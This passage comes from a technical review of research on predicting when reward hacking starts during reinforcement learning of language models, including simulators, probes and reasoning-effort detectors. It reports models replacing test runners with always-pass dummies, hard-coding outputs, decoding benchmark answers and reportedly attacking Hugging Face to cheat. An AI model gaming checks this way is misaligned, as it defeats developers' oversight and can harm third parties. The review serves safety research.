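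The two results may differ because Lyu and colleagues used groups of eight and patterns that each appeared in at most a few per cent of answers. Their judge also accepted some ordinary answers and rejected others, so the standard deviation hardly depended on the rare pattern. Both conditions make the $1/p_0$ rule more likely to hold. Prime Intellect also used a learning rate 100 times higher, so a few rewarded stories could have changed its model much more. The base rate clearly matters in both experiments, but converting it into a number of steps requires knowing the training set-up.

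Exposure, or how often the policy tries each pattern, predicts which pattern it exploits first, but not which one it ends up relying on. Final reliance depends more on how often the judge accepts each pattern. In several runs, a pattern that the judge accepted more often later overtook the first one. Early in training, a pattern becomes more common if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's ordinary answers. Once the first pattern makes up most of the answers in each group, another can become more common only if the judge accepts it more often than the first.

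### Competition with the real task

In most training runs, the reward also depends on the task. Suppose the task score varies between answers with variance $v$, independently of the behaviour. In a large group, the log-odds then grow at a rate of

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = \frac{\eta\, b\,p(1-p)}{\sqrt{v + b^2 p(1-p)}}.$$

If $v$ is zero, this is the square-root rule. If $v$ is large, the growth is proportional to $bp$, and the size of the bonus matters again. For example, suppose the bonus is 0.5 and the base rate is 1%. If half of the answers pass an all-or-nothing task, $v$ is 0.25, and the behaviour's log-odds rise about ten times more slowly than they would if every answer passed. The variance is also zero if every answer fails, so a hack should spread faster when the task is trivial or impossible.

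Prime Intellect found this pattern when it varied how the constraints counted in the first section's writing task, with "silver" as the hidden word. The total reward was a weighted average of the visible score and the bonus.

| How the constraints counted | Visible score during training | Step at which half of the answers contained "silver" |
|---|---|---|
| All had to be met | Near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest one counted | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
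| Meeting any one was enough | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all of them | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven of them | Rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

The hack appeared sooner when the model could not do the task or had already solved it, and later when the model could still improve. Prime Intellect explains this as competition between two sources of gradient. The formula gives a more specific reason, but it applies only if training divides by the standard deviation. The differences are moderate, and because each setting has only one measured onset, the gap between 51 and 58 could easily be chance.

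Banning the letter "v", which was meant to block the hack by ruling out "silver", also made the hack worse. The ban made so many other words unusable that the visible score soon stopped rising, and the model began optimizing the hidden reward instead. Telling the model not to write about metals made the hack take off sooner, at step 41 instead of 64 in the 1-billion-parameter model and at step 53 instead of 66 in a 3-billion-parameter model. Prime Intellect suspects that mentioning metals raised the base rate of "silver" in the model's output, despite the "not".

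#### Hacks that replace a correct answer

An easy task does not always speed up hacking. The word "silver" earns a bonus on top of the task score, but the patterns in Lyu and colleagues' experiments take the place of a solution. The judge gives either 1 or 0, so a successful hack earns no more than a correct answer. If the judge accepts a share $q$ of the policy's current answers, a rare pattern's log-odds grow roughly in proportion to

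$$p\,\frac{a - q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}.$$

Early in training, the easily fooled judges accepted 19–23% of answers to hard problems and 61–67% of answers to easy ones. A pattern that these judges accept half the time therefore does better than the average answer on hard problems but worse on easy ones, where training should suppress it.

Two studies found that policies exploited flaws less often when the problems were easier. Lyu and colleagues compared 12 pairs of runs that differed only in the difficulty of the problems. In seven pairs, the policy exploited a pattern on the hard problems but not on the easy ones, and the reverse never happened. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) reports that easier problems slowed hacking in a coding environment and lowered its final rate. Training for 800 steps instead of 400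 barely changed that rate, so the easier problems had not merely delayed the hacking.

The order of the problems also matters. Deng and colleagues found that starting with easy problems led to earlier hacking than many other orders. They suggest this order leaves the difficult problems for later, when few correct answers compete with whatever hacks the policy has discovered.

A developer has to know whether a hack adds to the task reward or replaces it. Once a policy has mastered the task, it may be able to raise its reward only through extra length or flattery, while it gains nothing by overwriting tests, which it already passes.

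### When the behaviour accompanies good answers

The calculation so far has assumed that answers with the behaviour are otherwise as good as answers without it. If their average task score differs by $\Delta$, the slope of the reward becomes

$$p(1-p)\,(b + \Delta).$$

Behaviour that tends to accompany good answers should therefore spread sooner, because training on the task already favours it.

In the environment they call CHERRL, Wang and colleagues tested this with the four rewarded features described in the first section, each on a set of health questions and a set of instructions. The bonus was 0.5 in every run. They measured the link with task success by an odds ratio over the first 60 steps:

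$$\text{OR} = \frac{\text{odds of the behaviour among successful answers}}{\text{odds of the behaviour among unsuccessful answers}}.$$

A value above 1 means the behaviour was more common in successful answers. They dated the onset to when the average bonus and the share of top-scoring answers showing the behaviour had both reached set thresholds. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds, from 0.08 to 0.12 for the bonus and from 15% to 30% for the share, and took the most common result.

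| Task | Rewarded behaviour | Produced on request | Odds ratio | Onset (step) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Blessing phrases | 98.7% | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health | Specific words | 100% | 0.91 | 91 |
| Instructions | Specific words | 100% | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | Prescribed format | 66% | 0.86 | 301 |
| Health | Self-praise | 95% | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 95% | 0.53 | 478 |
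| Instructions | Blessing phrases | 98.7% | – | None |
| Health | Prescribed format | 66% | – | None |

Within each task, the policy exploited the behaviours in order of their odds ratios. Across all six runs with an onset, the rank correlation between odds ratio and onset was about −0.83. With only six runs, about 6% of random orderings would give a correlation at least that strong in either direction.

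The link between odds ratio and onset is less robust than Wang and colleagues suggest. They repeated two of the runs with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0 and conclude that behaviours with lower odds ratios still took longer to appear. But at both bonuses, the prescribed format on the instructions had a higher odds ratio than the specific words on the health questions and still appeared much later. With a bonus of 0.3, the format had a ratio of 0.88 and appeared at step 316, while the words had a ratio of 0.79 and appeared at step 133. The odds ratio also comes from the first 60 steps of the run itself, so it isn't available before training. For the blessing phrases, it became available only eight steps before the onset.

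The association with success also seems too weak to explain such long delays. Suppose half of the answers without self-praise succeed. With an odds ratio of 0.53, about 35% of the answers with self-praise would succeed. If success is worth 1 point, $\Delta$ is about −0.15, which lowers the gain from self-praise from 0.5 to 0.35 and should make the wait about 1.4 times as long. But on the instructions, self-praise took four times as long as the specific words. The calculation is rough, since Wang and colleagues counted any score above 0.5 as a success, but it suggests that most of the delay had another cause, and a low base rate is the obvious candidate.

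Larger bonuses made exploitation start earlier, but by less than the plain policy gradient would imply. Under that gradient, raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 should cut the number of steps before onset to less than a third. The number fell from 133 to 70 for the specific words on health questions, and only from 316 to 262 for the format on instructions. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards would weaken the bonus's effect in this way, because a larger bonus also makes the rewards vary more.

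#### Starting late and spreading slowly

Once a behaviour began to spread, it usually spread quickly. On the health questions, the share of top-scoring answers containing the specific words rose from 20% to 60% in 18 steps. But the prescribed format on the instructions took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%, and a larger bonus did not speed it up. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the format being hard to produce. That explanation is plausible, but it is based on one behaviour in one task.

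The policy exploited blessing phrases before anything else on the health questions but never exploited them on the instructions. The feature, the bonus and the starting model were the same in both cases, so no measure based only on the feature, such as its simplicity, could have predicted both results.

How easy a behaviour is to produce does not correctly predict the order in which behaviours appear either. Self-praise is easy to write, but on the instructions it appeared well after the much harder format. The format then spread slowly, so difficulty may affect how fast a behaviour spreads more than when it starts. To forecast both timing and speed, a developer would need to measure how often the policy shows the behaviour unasked and how reliably the policy can produce it when asked.

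Simplicity could still predict which behaviours are exploited first if a forecaster measured it in the policy itself, on the training prompts. In the kernel calculation from the second section, a pattern is simple if small changes to the weights change it a lot. In the one-parameter case, the slope of $p$ with respect to $\theta$ is $p(1-p)$, so a rare behaviour counts as hard to learn even if a text search can detect it perfectly. But this slope depends only on the base rate, which a developer can estimate far more easily by counting the answers that show the behaviour.

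Simplicity could still matter earlier, when a reward model learns what to reward. Neither CHERRL nor Prime Intellect's experiments included this stage, because the researchers chose which feature would earn the bonus.

### Exploits the policy hardly ever tries

A hack can be too rare to take hold in a run of finite length, although Prime Intellect concludes that no base rate is low enough to make a hack safe. In one check, Lyu and colleagues took a policy that had not been fine-tuned on the patterns and trained it against an easily fooled judge. Only five of its 76,800 answers were of the relevant kinds, and none of the patterns took hold. In the main runs, a pattern had appeared in between 234 and 804 rewarded answers before its onset.

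In *Investigating reward hacking*, the research group EleutherAI describes trying to produce reward hacking deliberately, using about 750 coding problems whose automatic checkers contained 26 kinds of flaw. Some flaws could be exploited just by adding a particular comment, but Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless they were prompted to look for hacks. In one run, the gap between the flawed checker's score and a secure checker's grew about five times more slowly than the reward. Part of that gap came from ordinary mistakes that the flawed checker missed.

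Lack of ability doesn't explain this, because a model that can do something on request won't necessarily do it unasked, as with the blessing phrases. EleutherAI fine-tuned two larger models, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B (an open model from OpenAI), on examples of 13 exploits and tested them on 13 others. When told to look for exploits, each model found about 35% of the new ones. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25% of the problems and Qwen fewer than 5%.

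#### Supplying knowledge of the hacks

Researchers who need a model to hack its reward often tell it about the hacks first. In a study of how reward hacking leads to other misbehaviour, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic either described the hacks in the prompt or trained the model on synthetic documents about them before reinforcement learning.

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the study at the UK AI Security Institute with open models. Their coding environment allowed three hacks, including ending the program with a success code before the tests ran. When the prompt described the hacks, all four models learned to use them in most runs, even though the prompt also told them not to.

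With about 70,000 synthetic documents and no hints in the prompt, two Olmo models learned to hack, but GPT-OSS 20B and 120B did not. The documents had taught the models about the hacks, but had not made most of the models noticeably more likely to use them. Golechha and colleagues also had to encourage exploration in these runs, partly by using larger groups, and harder problems led to more consistent hacking. Both changes fit the calculations above, since larger groups include more rare answers and hacks compete with fewer correct answers on harder problems.

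EleutherAI later built a similar model, *qwen3-8b-djinnsdf-dolci* (2026), from the same documents and about 3,000 more that described its own exploits. When asked to hack, the model succeeded on 2.1% of attempts, compared with 0.9% for the original Qwen3-8B. Nearly all of the increase was in three kinds of exploit that the original already used, and their order of frequency stayed the same. The documents also described other kinds, but the model did not start using them. During reinforcement learning, it came to hack almost every problem within tens of steps on problem sets where those three exploits were often possible, but not on sets where they were rarely possible.

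Whether a hack gets started therefore depends partly on the training problems. A policy may readily use an exploit that works on only one problem in a hundred, but training will seldom reward it.

#### Models that find hacks unaided

Models don't always need to be told about hacks to find them. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5 in varied coding environments without telling them about any hacks, and both models found their first hacks fairly easily. GPT-OSS even learned to replace the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success, which the researchers had not foreseen. They add that Anthropic reportedly had great difficulty getting its Claude models to find hacks without hints or documents.

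GPT-OSS failed to learn three hacks from documents alone in Golechha and colleagues' experiment. Yudelson and Ivanov offered the same model many more kinds of hack and ordered the environments to encourage exploration, so it had more chances to find one that worked. Kimi hacked less often at the start, was harder to train, and in one environment never discovered a hack.

Exploits that never appear in a sample from the starting policy are the hardest to rank. A count of zero in 4,000 answers is compatible with a true rate of nearly one in 1,300 or of one in a billion, and training would usually take far longer to find the exploit at the lower rate. The complexity of these exploits might help rank them when their counts are all zero.

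There is some evidence that models learn simpler exploits first. EleutherAI fine-tuned GPT-OSS 20B on examples of exploits and tracked how often it used other kinds that were not in the training data. At the first checkpoint, the model used two exploits in about 10,000 attempts. Four kinds did not appear until step 25 or later, and these were usually, but not always, more complicated than the early ones. Most of the early exploits also seemed to be accidents. At step 15, the reasoning before 62.5% of exploits contained no word such as "cheat" or "bypass", compared with 16.7% at step 44. Simple exploits are presumably easier to hit upon by accident, so they would be more common from the start. But the model was trained to imitate written examples and was not rewarded for successful exploits, so the order could be different in reinforcement learning.

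## Can the onset of a reward hack be forecast?

Developers may want to forecast when a known hack, such as tampering with tests, will take over a training run. They may also want to predict hacks that nobody has thought of yet. Simplicity could help more with these unknown hacks, because counting how often a behaviour appears in the starting model's answers requires knowing what to look for. But nearly all the evidence concerns known hacks.

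### Simulating a training run

The most thorough attempt to forecast a known hack is SimHack, a simulator that Deng and colleagues published in October 2026. They recorded 325 reinforcement learning runs in which Qwen3 models with 0.6 or 4 billion parameters wrote programs for LeetCode problems. Each run had one of two loopholes. In the first, the prompt named the function that would check the program, `run_tests()`, but omitted its code, so the model could write its own version that accepts any program. In the second, the prompt included a few example tests and an instruction to write minimal code that passes them, so the model could hard-code the expected outputs. A successful hack received the same reward as a correct program.

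For each problem, SimHack stores the probability that the model's answer will be correct, a hack, or anything else. It does not represent the model's weights. Deng and colleagues estimated the starting probabilities by sampling many answers to each problem before training. The simulator then repeatedly draws answers to the next problems in the training schedule and adjusts the probabilities for all problems in response.

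Let $z_{ik}$ be the starting log-odds of behaviour $k$ (correct or hack) on problem $i$, compared with "anything else". Let $\Delta_{ik}$ be the change that training has made to them, which starts at zero. The update is

$$\Delta_{ik} \leftarrow \Delta_{ik} + \rho\,\big(A_{ik}\,\Delta_{ik} + b_{ik}\big),$$

where $\rho$ follows the learning rate. The $A$ term strengthens or weakens changes that training has already made, and the $b$ term adds new ones. (The full version also smooths the updates over recent steps.) Both terms depend on the answers just drawn. For $b$,

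$$b_{ik} = v_{ik}\cdot \overline{a\,u}.$$

Here $a$ is an answer's advantage within its group, as in GRPO, and $u$ is a short vector for that answer's problem and behaviour. The bar means an average over the correct and hacking answers in the batch. The simulator learns the vectors $u$ and $v$ from earlier runs. If $v$ for hacking on one problem points in the same direction as $u$ for hacking on another, rewarding the hack on the second problem makes hacking more likely on the first.

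The product of $u$ and $v$ plays much the same role as the neural tangent kernel, but SimHack estimates one example's influence on another from training results instead of computing it from gradients.

#### How accurate the forecasts were

Deng and colleagues fitted SimHack to ten runs of the smaller model, all with the same random order of problems. They then simulated eight training recipes for the larger model, 100 times each. A recipe consists of the starting model, the order of the problems and settings such as the learning rate. They also ran each recipe ten times for real. For comparison, they forecast the onset from five of the real runs, then scored this forecast and the simulated one against the other five.

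| | SimHack | Five real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the median onset | 11.3% | 23.5% |
| Rank correlation between forecast and actual onsets | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Loss for the 20th percentile of onsets | 0.079 | 0.083 |

Repeated runs of one recipe can start hacking at quite different steps, so the median of five runs is a noisy estimate. This helps explain how a simulator fitted to a smaller model could beat a forecast from real runs of the recipe in question. The result being forecast is also a median of five runs, so it is noisy too. If the two sets of runs are equally noisy, even someone who knew the true median would miss by about $23.5\%/\sqrt{2}$, or 17%. SimHack's error is below that, so some of its lead is probably luck.

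The recipe with a lower learning rate also made the test easier. Both methods had an error of exactly zero on it, probably because most runs never reached the threshold and Deng and colleagues recorded the last step as the onset for those runs. Without this recipe, the average errors are 12.9% and 26.9%.

The last row of the table matters most to a cautious developer. It shows the loss for forecasts of the 20th percentile, the step by which a fifth of runs have started to hack. This loss penalises a forecast that is too late four times as heavily as one that is too early. SimHack was hardly better than five real runs on this measure.

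The ten reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours in total, while a single run of the larger model took about 49, so SimHack can compare many recipes with relatively little compute. However, these figures exclude the sampling before training, which produced about a million answers (1,024 for each of 992 problems), roughly 20 times as many as a typical run of the larger model produces.

### Why a higher base rate can mean a later onset

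Deng and colleagues found that a policy that hacked more often at the start could take much longer to reach the onset. In Prime Intellect's hidden-word experiment, the more common words took off sooner, which seems to show the opposite. But that experiment changed only the word, keeping the model, task and settings the same, while Deng and colleagues changed the recipe and the starting policy. In their main test, all eight recipes started from the same policy, so the base rate was identical and couldn't have ranked them.

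When the starting policies differ, the base rate leaves out the competition from correct answers. Suppose a hack always succeeds and a share $q$ of the policy's current answers earn full reward. The formula in the previous section then implies that the log-odds of a rare hack rise in proportion to

$$p\,\sqrt{\frac{1-q}{q}}.$$

For a weak policy that hacks in 1% of answers and earns full reward on 20%, the product is $0.01 \times 2 = 0.02$. For a stronger policy that hacks in 2% and earns full reward on 80%, it is $0.02 \times 0.5 = 0.01$. The stronger policy's hack therefore starts to spread half as fast, even though its base rate is twice as high. Deng and colleagues did not test this explanation.

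Their base rate also includes hacks that earn no extra reward. They count a correct program as a hack if it comes with a `run_tests()` that would accept anything, even though the program would have earned the same reward without that function. A better predictor would count only the hacks that training rewards, as Lyu and colleagues' measure of exposure does.

The second loophole provides a hint that simplicity might help predict which hack will dominate, beyond counting how often each appears at first. Among answers that passed only the example tests, ordinary wrong programs were fairly common at first and blatant hard-coding was much rarer, yet hard-coding eventually dominated. Deng and colleagues used the fitted simulator to find the problems where rewarding a hack most increased hacking on other problems. In the top example, the program returned memorised answers for three grid sizes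 and zero for every other size.

Hard-coding works the same way on every problem, whereas a wrong algorithm is usually specific to one, so rewarding hard-coding on one problem may teach the model to do it on others. In terms of the kernel, hard-coding would be the simpler pattern despite its low base rate. This is only a possible reading, because Deng and colleagues did not measure how simple either behaviour was.

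SimHack also doesn't forecast which of several proxy features a model will exploit first. Each environment had one loophole, and the simulator treated all hacks as a single behaviour. It could in principle track several kinds of hack separately, but only if a detector could label each kind in the reference runs.

### Choosing the order of the problems

Because a simulation takes so little compute, Deng and colleagues could use SimHack to compare many orders of the same problems. They designed several orders by hand to delay hacking, chose the four with the best forecasts, and trained the model on them. Their baselines were a random order, an easy-first order, and two orders sorted by how often the starting model hacked each problem.

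The four chosen orders delayed the onset by an average of 96.6% compared with the baselines, so an onset at step 100 would move to about step 197. Up to the onset, the model also wrote correct programs without hacking 4.7% more often in relative terms. Across all eight orders, the forecast and actual onsets had a rank correlation of 0.79.

It isn't clear how much of the delay the simulator caused. The designers were already trying to delay hacking, and Deng and colleagues report no real runs of the designs that SimHack rejected. The baselines also included easy-first, one of the orders that led to early hacking. Developers often start with easy problems to help the model learn, and they may have it write 32 or 64 answers per problem instead of 16 for reasons unrelated to safety. Either choice can unintentionally make hacking start earlier.

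### Warning signs during training

A forecaster who can examine the run while it is under way has more evidence. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, looked for changes in a model that precede visible hacking and called what they found PRIME.

They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen coding model against an incomplete set of tests with three loopholes. One loophole let a program pass by returning an object that compares as equal to any value. They counted a program as a hack if it scored at least 80% on the incomplete tests and less than 10% on the full ones. They defined onset as the first checkpoint at which the hack rate was at least 25% for two evaluations in a row, whereas SimHack required only a single step at 50%.

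At each checkpoint, they showed the model the same programming tasks with finished solutions and asked three questions:

1. Does this solution solve the task?
2. Would a limited set of tests accept it?
3. Is there a specific way in which it could pass such tests without solving the task?

Two other language models scored each reply from 0 to 5. The measures for the three questions passed a fixed threshold at about steps 27, 47 and 103, in that order. Sustained hacking began at about step 164.

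To make the forecast, Beigi and colleagues took only the solutions that were hacks and calculated the share for which the model gave a good reply (4 or 5) to all three questions. When this share was about 55%, sustained hacking was at most about 20 steps away. At 35%, it was about 40 steps away, and at 15%, more than 60.

The probe score and the hack rate both rise during training, so the score might just be an indirect measure of the current hack rate. To check, Beigi and colleagues grouped 200 checkpoints from before the onset by probe score and current hack rate. The table shows each group's hack rate 20 steps later.

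| Probe score | Hack rate now under 5% | Hack rate now 5–15% | Hack rate now 15–30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 12% | 25% |
| Middle | 18% | 31% | 48% |
| High | 37% | 56% | 63% |

The probe adds information beyond the current hack rate. A model that rarely hacked but had a high probe score went on to hack more than one that already hacked in 15–30% of its answers but had a low score. A higher score preceded both an earlier onset and a higher hack rate.

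The probe would work less well for an unknown hack, because its questions include a warning that the tests may be limited, and the solutions the model judges contain exploits that the researchers already knew. Scores also may not be comparable between models. Llama 3 8B Instruct had the highest score, 82%, in a comparison of smaller models, but hacked less than the other instruction-tuned models.

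Beigi and colleagues could also detect the three abilities in the model's internal activations, a few steps earlier than in its replies. But they built this measure from a checkpoint at step 200, after hacking had begun, so a developer couldn't use it as a warning in a first run.

#### What happened after the reward changed

At about step 180, when the hack rate was 40%, the researchers copied the model and continued training each copy with a different reward. When they closed two of the three loopholes, the model switched to the third, which soon made up 85–91% of its hacks. The model's ability to explain that exploit rose 12 to 17 steps before its use of the exploit did. Probing this ability could therefore give some warning of which known hack would come next.

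Another copy earned reward only for passing the full tests. Its hack rate fell to 3%, but its probe score stayed at about 73%. When the researchers restored the flawed tests after 80 steps, sustained hacking returned within 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time. A model that has hacked before may therefore start hacking much sooner than a new model with the same low hack rate.

The original run does not support a rule that models learn the proxy before the target. The share of programs that passed the full tests peaked at 49% near step 100, well before sustained hacking began, and then fell to 12%. The model became more competent before it replaced real solutions with hacks, even though a hack such as an object that equals everything takes only a few lines of code.

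### Effort as a measure of simplicity

A hack may also count as simple if it earns the reward with little reasoning. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, turned this idea into a detection method, TRACE. They cut off a model's written reasoning at various points, make it answer at once, and record the average reward $\hat{R}$. If $c$ is the share of the reasoning that remains, the score is the area under the curve:

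$$\text{TRACE} = \int_0^1 \mathbb{E}\big[\hat{R} \mid c\big]\,dc.$$

A model that earns the reward 90% of the time at every cut-off scores 0.9. One that always fails when cut off before the last tenth of its reasoning, and always succeeds after that, scores 0.1. The first model may write as much reasoning as the second, but it can usually earn the reward without most of it.

In one experiment, the prompt for each mathematics problem contained the answer, disguised as a problem number. The models learned to copy it while still writing plausible solutions. In a 3-billion-parameter model, TRACE distinguished copied answers from honest ones with an F1 score near 1.0, compared with about 0.7 for a much larger model that read the reasoning. The length of the reasoning could not be used to detect hacking, because it changed in similar ways whether or not a model was hacking.

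Effort fits the policy's side of the problem better than description length does, because it measures how easily a model can produce a rewarded answer rather than how easily it can detect a feature. A developer could measure effort before training by asking the starting model to use a loophole and comparing how much reasoning that takes with how much an honest solution takes. Wang and colleagues did not try this.

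They did, however, vary the difficulty of a hack while keeping the task the same. They replaced hints that stated the answer, such as 12, with calculations of one to three steps that lead to it, such as 3×3+3. With the direct hint, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model earned nearly the full reward within a few training steps. Each additional step in the calculation delayed this, but the reward eventually came close to the maximum in every case.

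Of the experiments on policies, this one comes closest to varying simplicity alone. But the starting model probably also reached the hinted answer less often when it had to calculate that answer. Measuring how often it did so before training might have predicted the same order, so the experiment doesn't show that effort is a better predictor than this base rate.

Effort also has limits as a signal. Wang and colleagues flag a model as hacking when it scores higher than the starting model, which works less well if the starting model already hacks. An honest model can also score high if it keeps reasoning after it has found the answer. The method doesn't apply to proxies such as length or flattery when the model writes no reasoning before its answer.

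### Hacks that nobody has listed

Wang and colleagues also used TRACE to look for a loophole without specifying it in advance. They put the disguised answers into about a quarter of the training problems. Once the model had learned to use them, they sorted its responses into two groups by TRACE score and asked a language model to compare the groups. The language model found that the problem number was the loophole. It did not find the loophole when they sorted the responses with the monitor that reads reasoning. TRACE can save a developer a long search for a loophole, but only after the model has started to hack.

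The same is true of an AI agent that a different team, Wang and colleagues, tested on the six CHERRL runs that led to hacking. The agent received the prompts, answers, scores and grading criteria from each step, but wasn't told about the planted bias. By comparing early and late answers, it dated the onset to within 16 steps in five of the runs. It was 82 steps off in the run that rewarded a prescribed format, where the hack spread slowly. Two simpler monitors, which judged each step separately, missed three of the six hacks.

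EleutherAI came closer to forecasting which hack would appear, though still from a list. In its fine-tuning runs with GPT-OSS 20B, most exploits were at first too rare to measure by ordinary sampling. The researchers therefore gave the model the opening words of a line of reasoning likely to lead to an exploit, then corrected for how unlikely the model was to write those words itself. This is importance sampling. If $q(y)$ is the probability that the researchers' method picks opening $y$, $p(y)$ is the probability that the model would write it, and $E$ is 1 if an exploit follows and 0 otherwise, the estimated rate is

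$$\hat{p} = \text{average of } E\,\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}.$$

The early estimates were far too low. At the first checkpoint, they put the rate at about three exploits per billion answers, when the real rate was about three per 10,000. The method searched only for deliberate exploits, so it missed the accidental ones that were most common early on.

The trend in the estimates was more useful. After the first few checkpoints, it ranked all six cases in which a model later used a type of exploit more than 10% of the time above the ten in which it did not. But eight of those ten came from models that had never trained on exploits, so the trend mostly had to distinguish those models from the one that had. EleutherAI acknowledges that forecasting a real reinforcement learning run would be much harder.

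Simplicity cannot fill this gap, because too many features are simple. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes how several versions of ChatGPT came to mention goblins and gremlins far too often. OpenAI had trained a reward model to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, and it gave higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures. The word "goblin" is easy to detect and to write, but so are thousands of other words. A developer would have had to compare the reward model's scores for answers with and without each word to single it out in advance, and that comparison requires no theory of simplicity.

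### Hacks that need a more capable model

Some hacks appear only when a model becomes capable enough to find them. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) gives an early demonstration, using small networks trained from scratch on tasks such as controlling traffic, with nine flawed rewards. In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the networks got larger. In four of these it fell suddenly, because the network had switched to a different strategy.

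In one case, the network controlled a car that had to merge onto a highway, and its reward was the average speed of all the cars. Smaller networks merged, which slowed traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp, which kept the many cars on the highway moving but meant that the stopped car's passengers never arrived. Pan and colleagues conclude that extrapolating visible trends would miss some hacks.

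Simplicity can explain this result only after the fact. Stopping is about the simplest thing a car can do, so a rule that networks learn simple hacks first would predict that small networks learn it too. But the hack could also be called complex if only larger networks can discover that stopping increases the proxy reward. Both descriptions are reasonable, so unless researchers choose a measure of simplicity in advance, the rule would fit either result.

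Rogero finds the same dependence on capability in recent language models, whose hacks have become more elaborate. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes tried to work out which benchmark it was taking, find the encoded answers online and decode them. It succeeded in two documented cases and failed in 16. In July 2026, OpenAI models carried out cyberattacks on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on their tests.

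Rogero also reports that models often try a harder way to cheat when developers block an easier one. Models that can't find leaked answers on the web may look for the test's source code, and those that lose access to the code may look for copies elsewhere. A simple-first rule predicts this order. But the examples come from different models and tests, and developers tend to block the most obvious route first, so the order partly reflects their choices.

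More capable models don't always hack more often. In the comparisons Rogero cites, the coding company Cursor found that they generally do, except for GPT models. ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks that models can pass only by cheating, found the same trend except for Claude models, while SpecBench, another benchmark, found the opposite trend. A further benchmark found that models that don't hack standard tasks may start to when the tasks get harder.

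Forecasts based on runs of a small model can miss hacks that a larger model is better able to carry out. SimHack's forecasts carried over from a model with 0.6 billion parameters to one with 4 billion, but both models could exploit the loopholes. In Beigi and colleagues' environment, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters had a final hack rate of 8%, compared with 48% for one with 7 billion. A simulator fitted to the smaller model would have had few examples of hacking in its data, and a developer could easily have concluded that the environment was safe.

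## Does knowing the likely hack help to prevent it?

A developer who knows which proxy feature a model will exploit can change the data, the reward or the training procedure. In one attempt, balancing preference data by length removed a reward model's length bias on WebGPT but left the model barely better than chance. In another, using simulation to choose the order of problems delayed hacking. Other methods use the order in which a network learns features. If it learns the proxy first, its early mistakes should point to the examples where the proxy fails, even if nobody has labelled them.

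### Learning from early mistakes

*Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) first examines when a correlated feature does harm. The researchers trained networks on coloured digits in which colour and digit nearly always went together. Networks trained to name the digit were 50.3% accurate on images without the correlation, compared with 96.4% for a network trained on uncorrelated data. Networks trained to name the colour stayed close to 100% accurate. The correlation was the same in both cases, so it only did harm when the proxy was the easier feature.

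The training curves differed too. When colour was the proxy, the network quickly fitted the images where colour gave the right answer, while its loss on the others rose at first. When the digit was the proxy, the two groups of images had almost the same loss throughout training.

The method trains two networks side by side. The first has a loss function that emphasises examples it already gets right, which makes it rely even more on the proxy. The second gives each example the weight

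$$W = \frac{L_1}{L_1 + L_2},$$

where $L_1$ and $L_2$ are the two networks' losses on that example. If the first network has a loss of 3 and the second a loss of 1, the weight is 0.75. When colour matched the digit in 99.5% of the training images, this raised accuracy on balanced test images from 35.3% to 63.4%.

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, use a simpler procedure:

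1. Train a network in the ordinary way for a limited number of epochs.
2. Collect all the training examples that it gets wrong. This is the error set.
3. Build a new training set that repeats each example in the error set several times and includes every other example once.
4. Train a second network on the new set.

On Waterbirds, the group that ordinary training handled worst made up 1.2% of the training images but 19.1% of the error set. The error set included 87.5% of that group's images. The table shows worst-group accuracy on the four tasks in Kirichenko and colleagues' last-layer experiments. Group DRO, which minimises the loss on the worst group, requires the proxy's value for every training example.

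| Task | Ordinary training | Just Train Twice | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land bird or water bird | 72.6% | 86.7% | 91.4% |
| Blond hair or not | 47.2% | 81.1% | 88.9% |
| Whether one sentence contradicts another | 67.9% | 72.6% | 77.7% |
| Whether a comment is toxic | 57.4% | 69.3% | 69.9% |

On Waterbirds, the method worked best when the first network trained for 40 to 60 epochs, and stopping earlier or later gave a less useful error set. Liu and colleagues chose the stopping time and other settings with a small validation set labelled with the proxy's value. When they tuned for average accuracy instead, accuracy on the worst group fell to 62.5% for birds and 40.6% for hair colour, lower than with ordinary training. A developer using the method therefore doesn't have to label the proxy throughout the training data, but still has to know what the proxy is.

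Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, calculate when the two kinds of example become distinguishable. For a wide two-layer network early in training, a proxy's contribution to the output after $t$ steps is roughly proportional to

$$t\,\|v\|^2\,\frac{n_{\text{same}} - n_{\text{other}}}{n},$$

where $\|v\|$ is the strength of the proxy in the input, $n_{\text{same}}$ and $n_{\text{other}}$ are the numbers of examples with the proxy in the class it predicts and in the other class, and $n$ is the total. In the terms used for image networks earlier, this multiplies availability by predictivity. If the product is large enough, examples where the proxy works and examples where it fails soon receive clearly different outputs.

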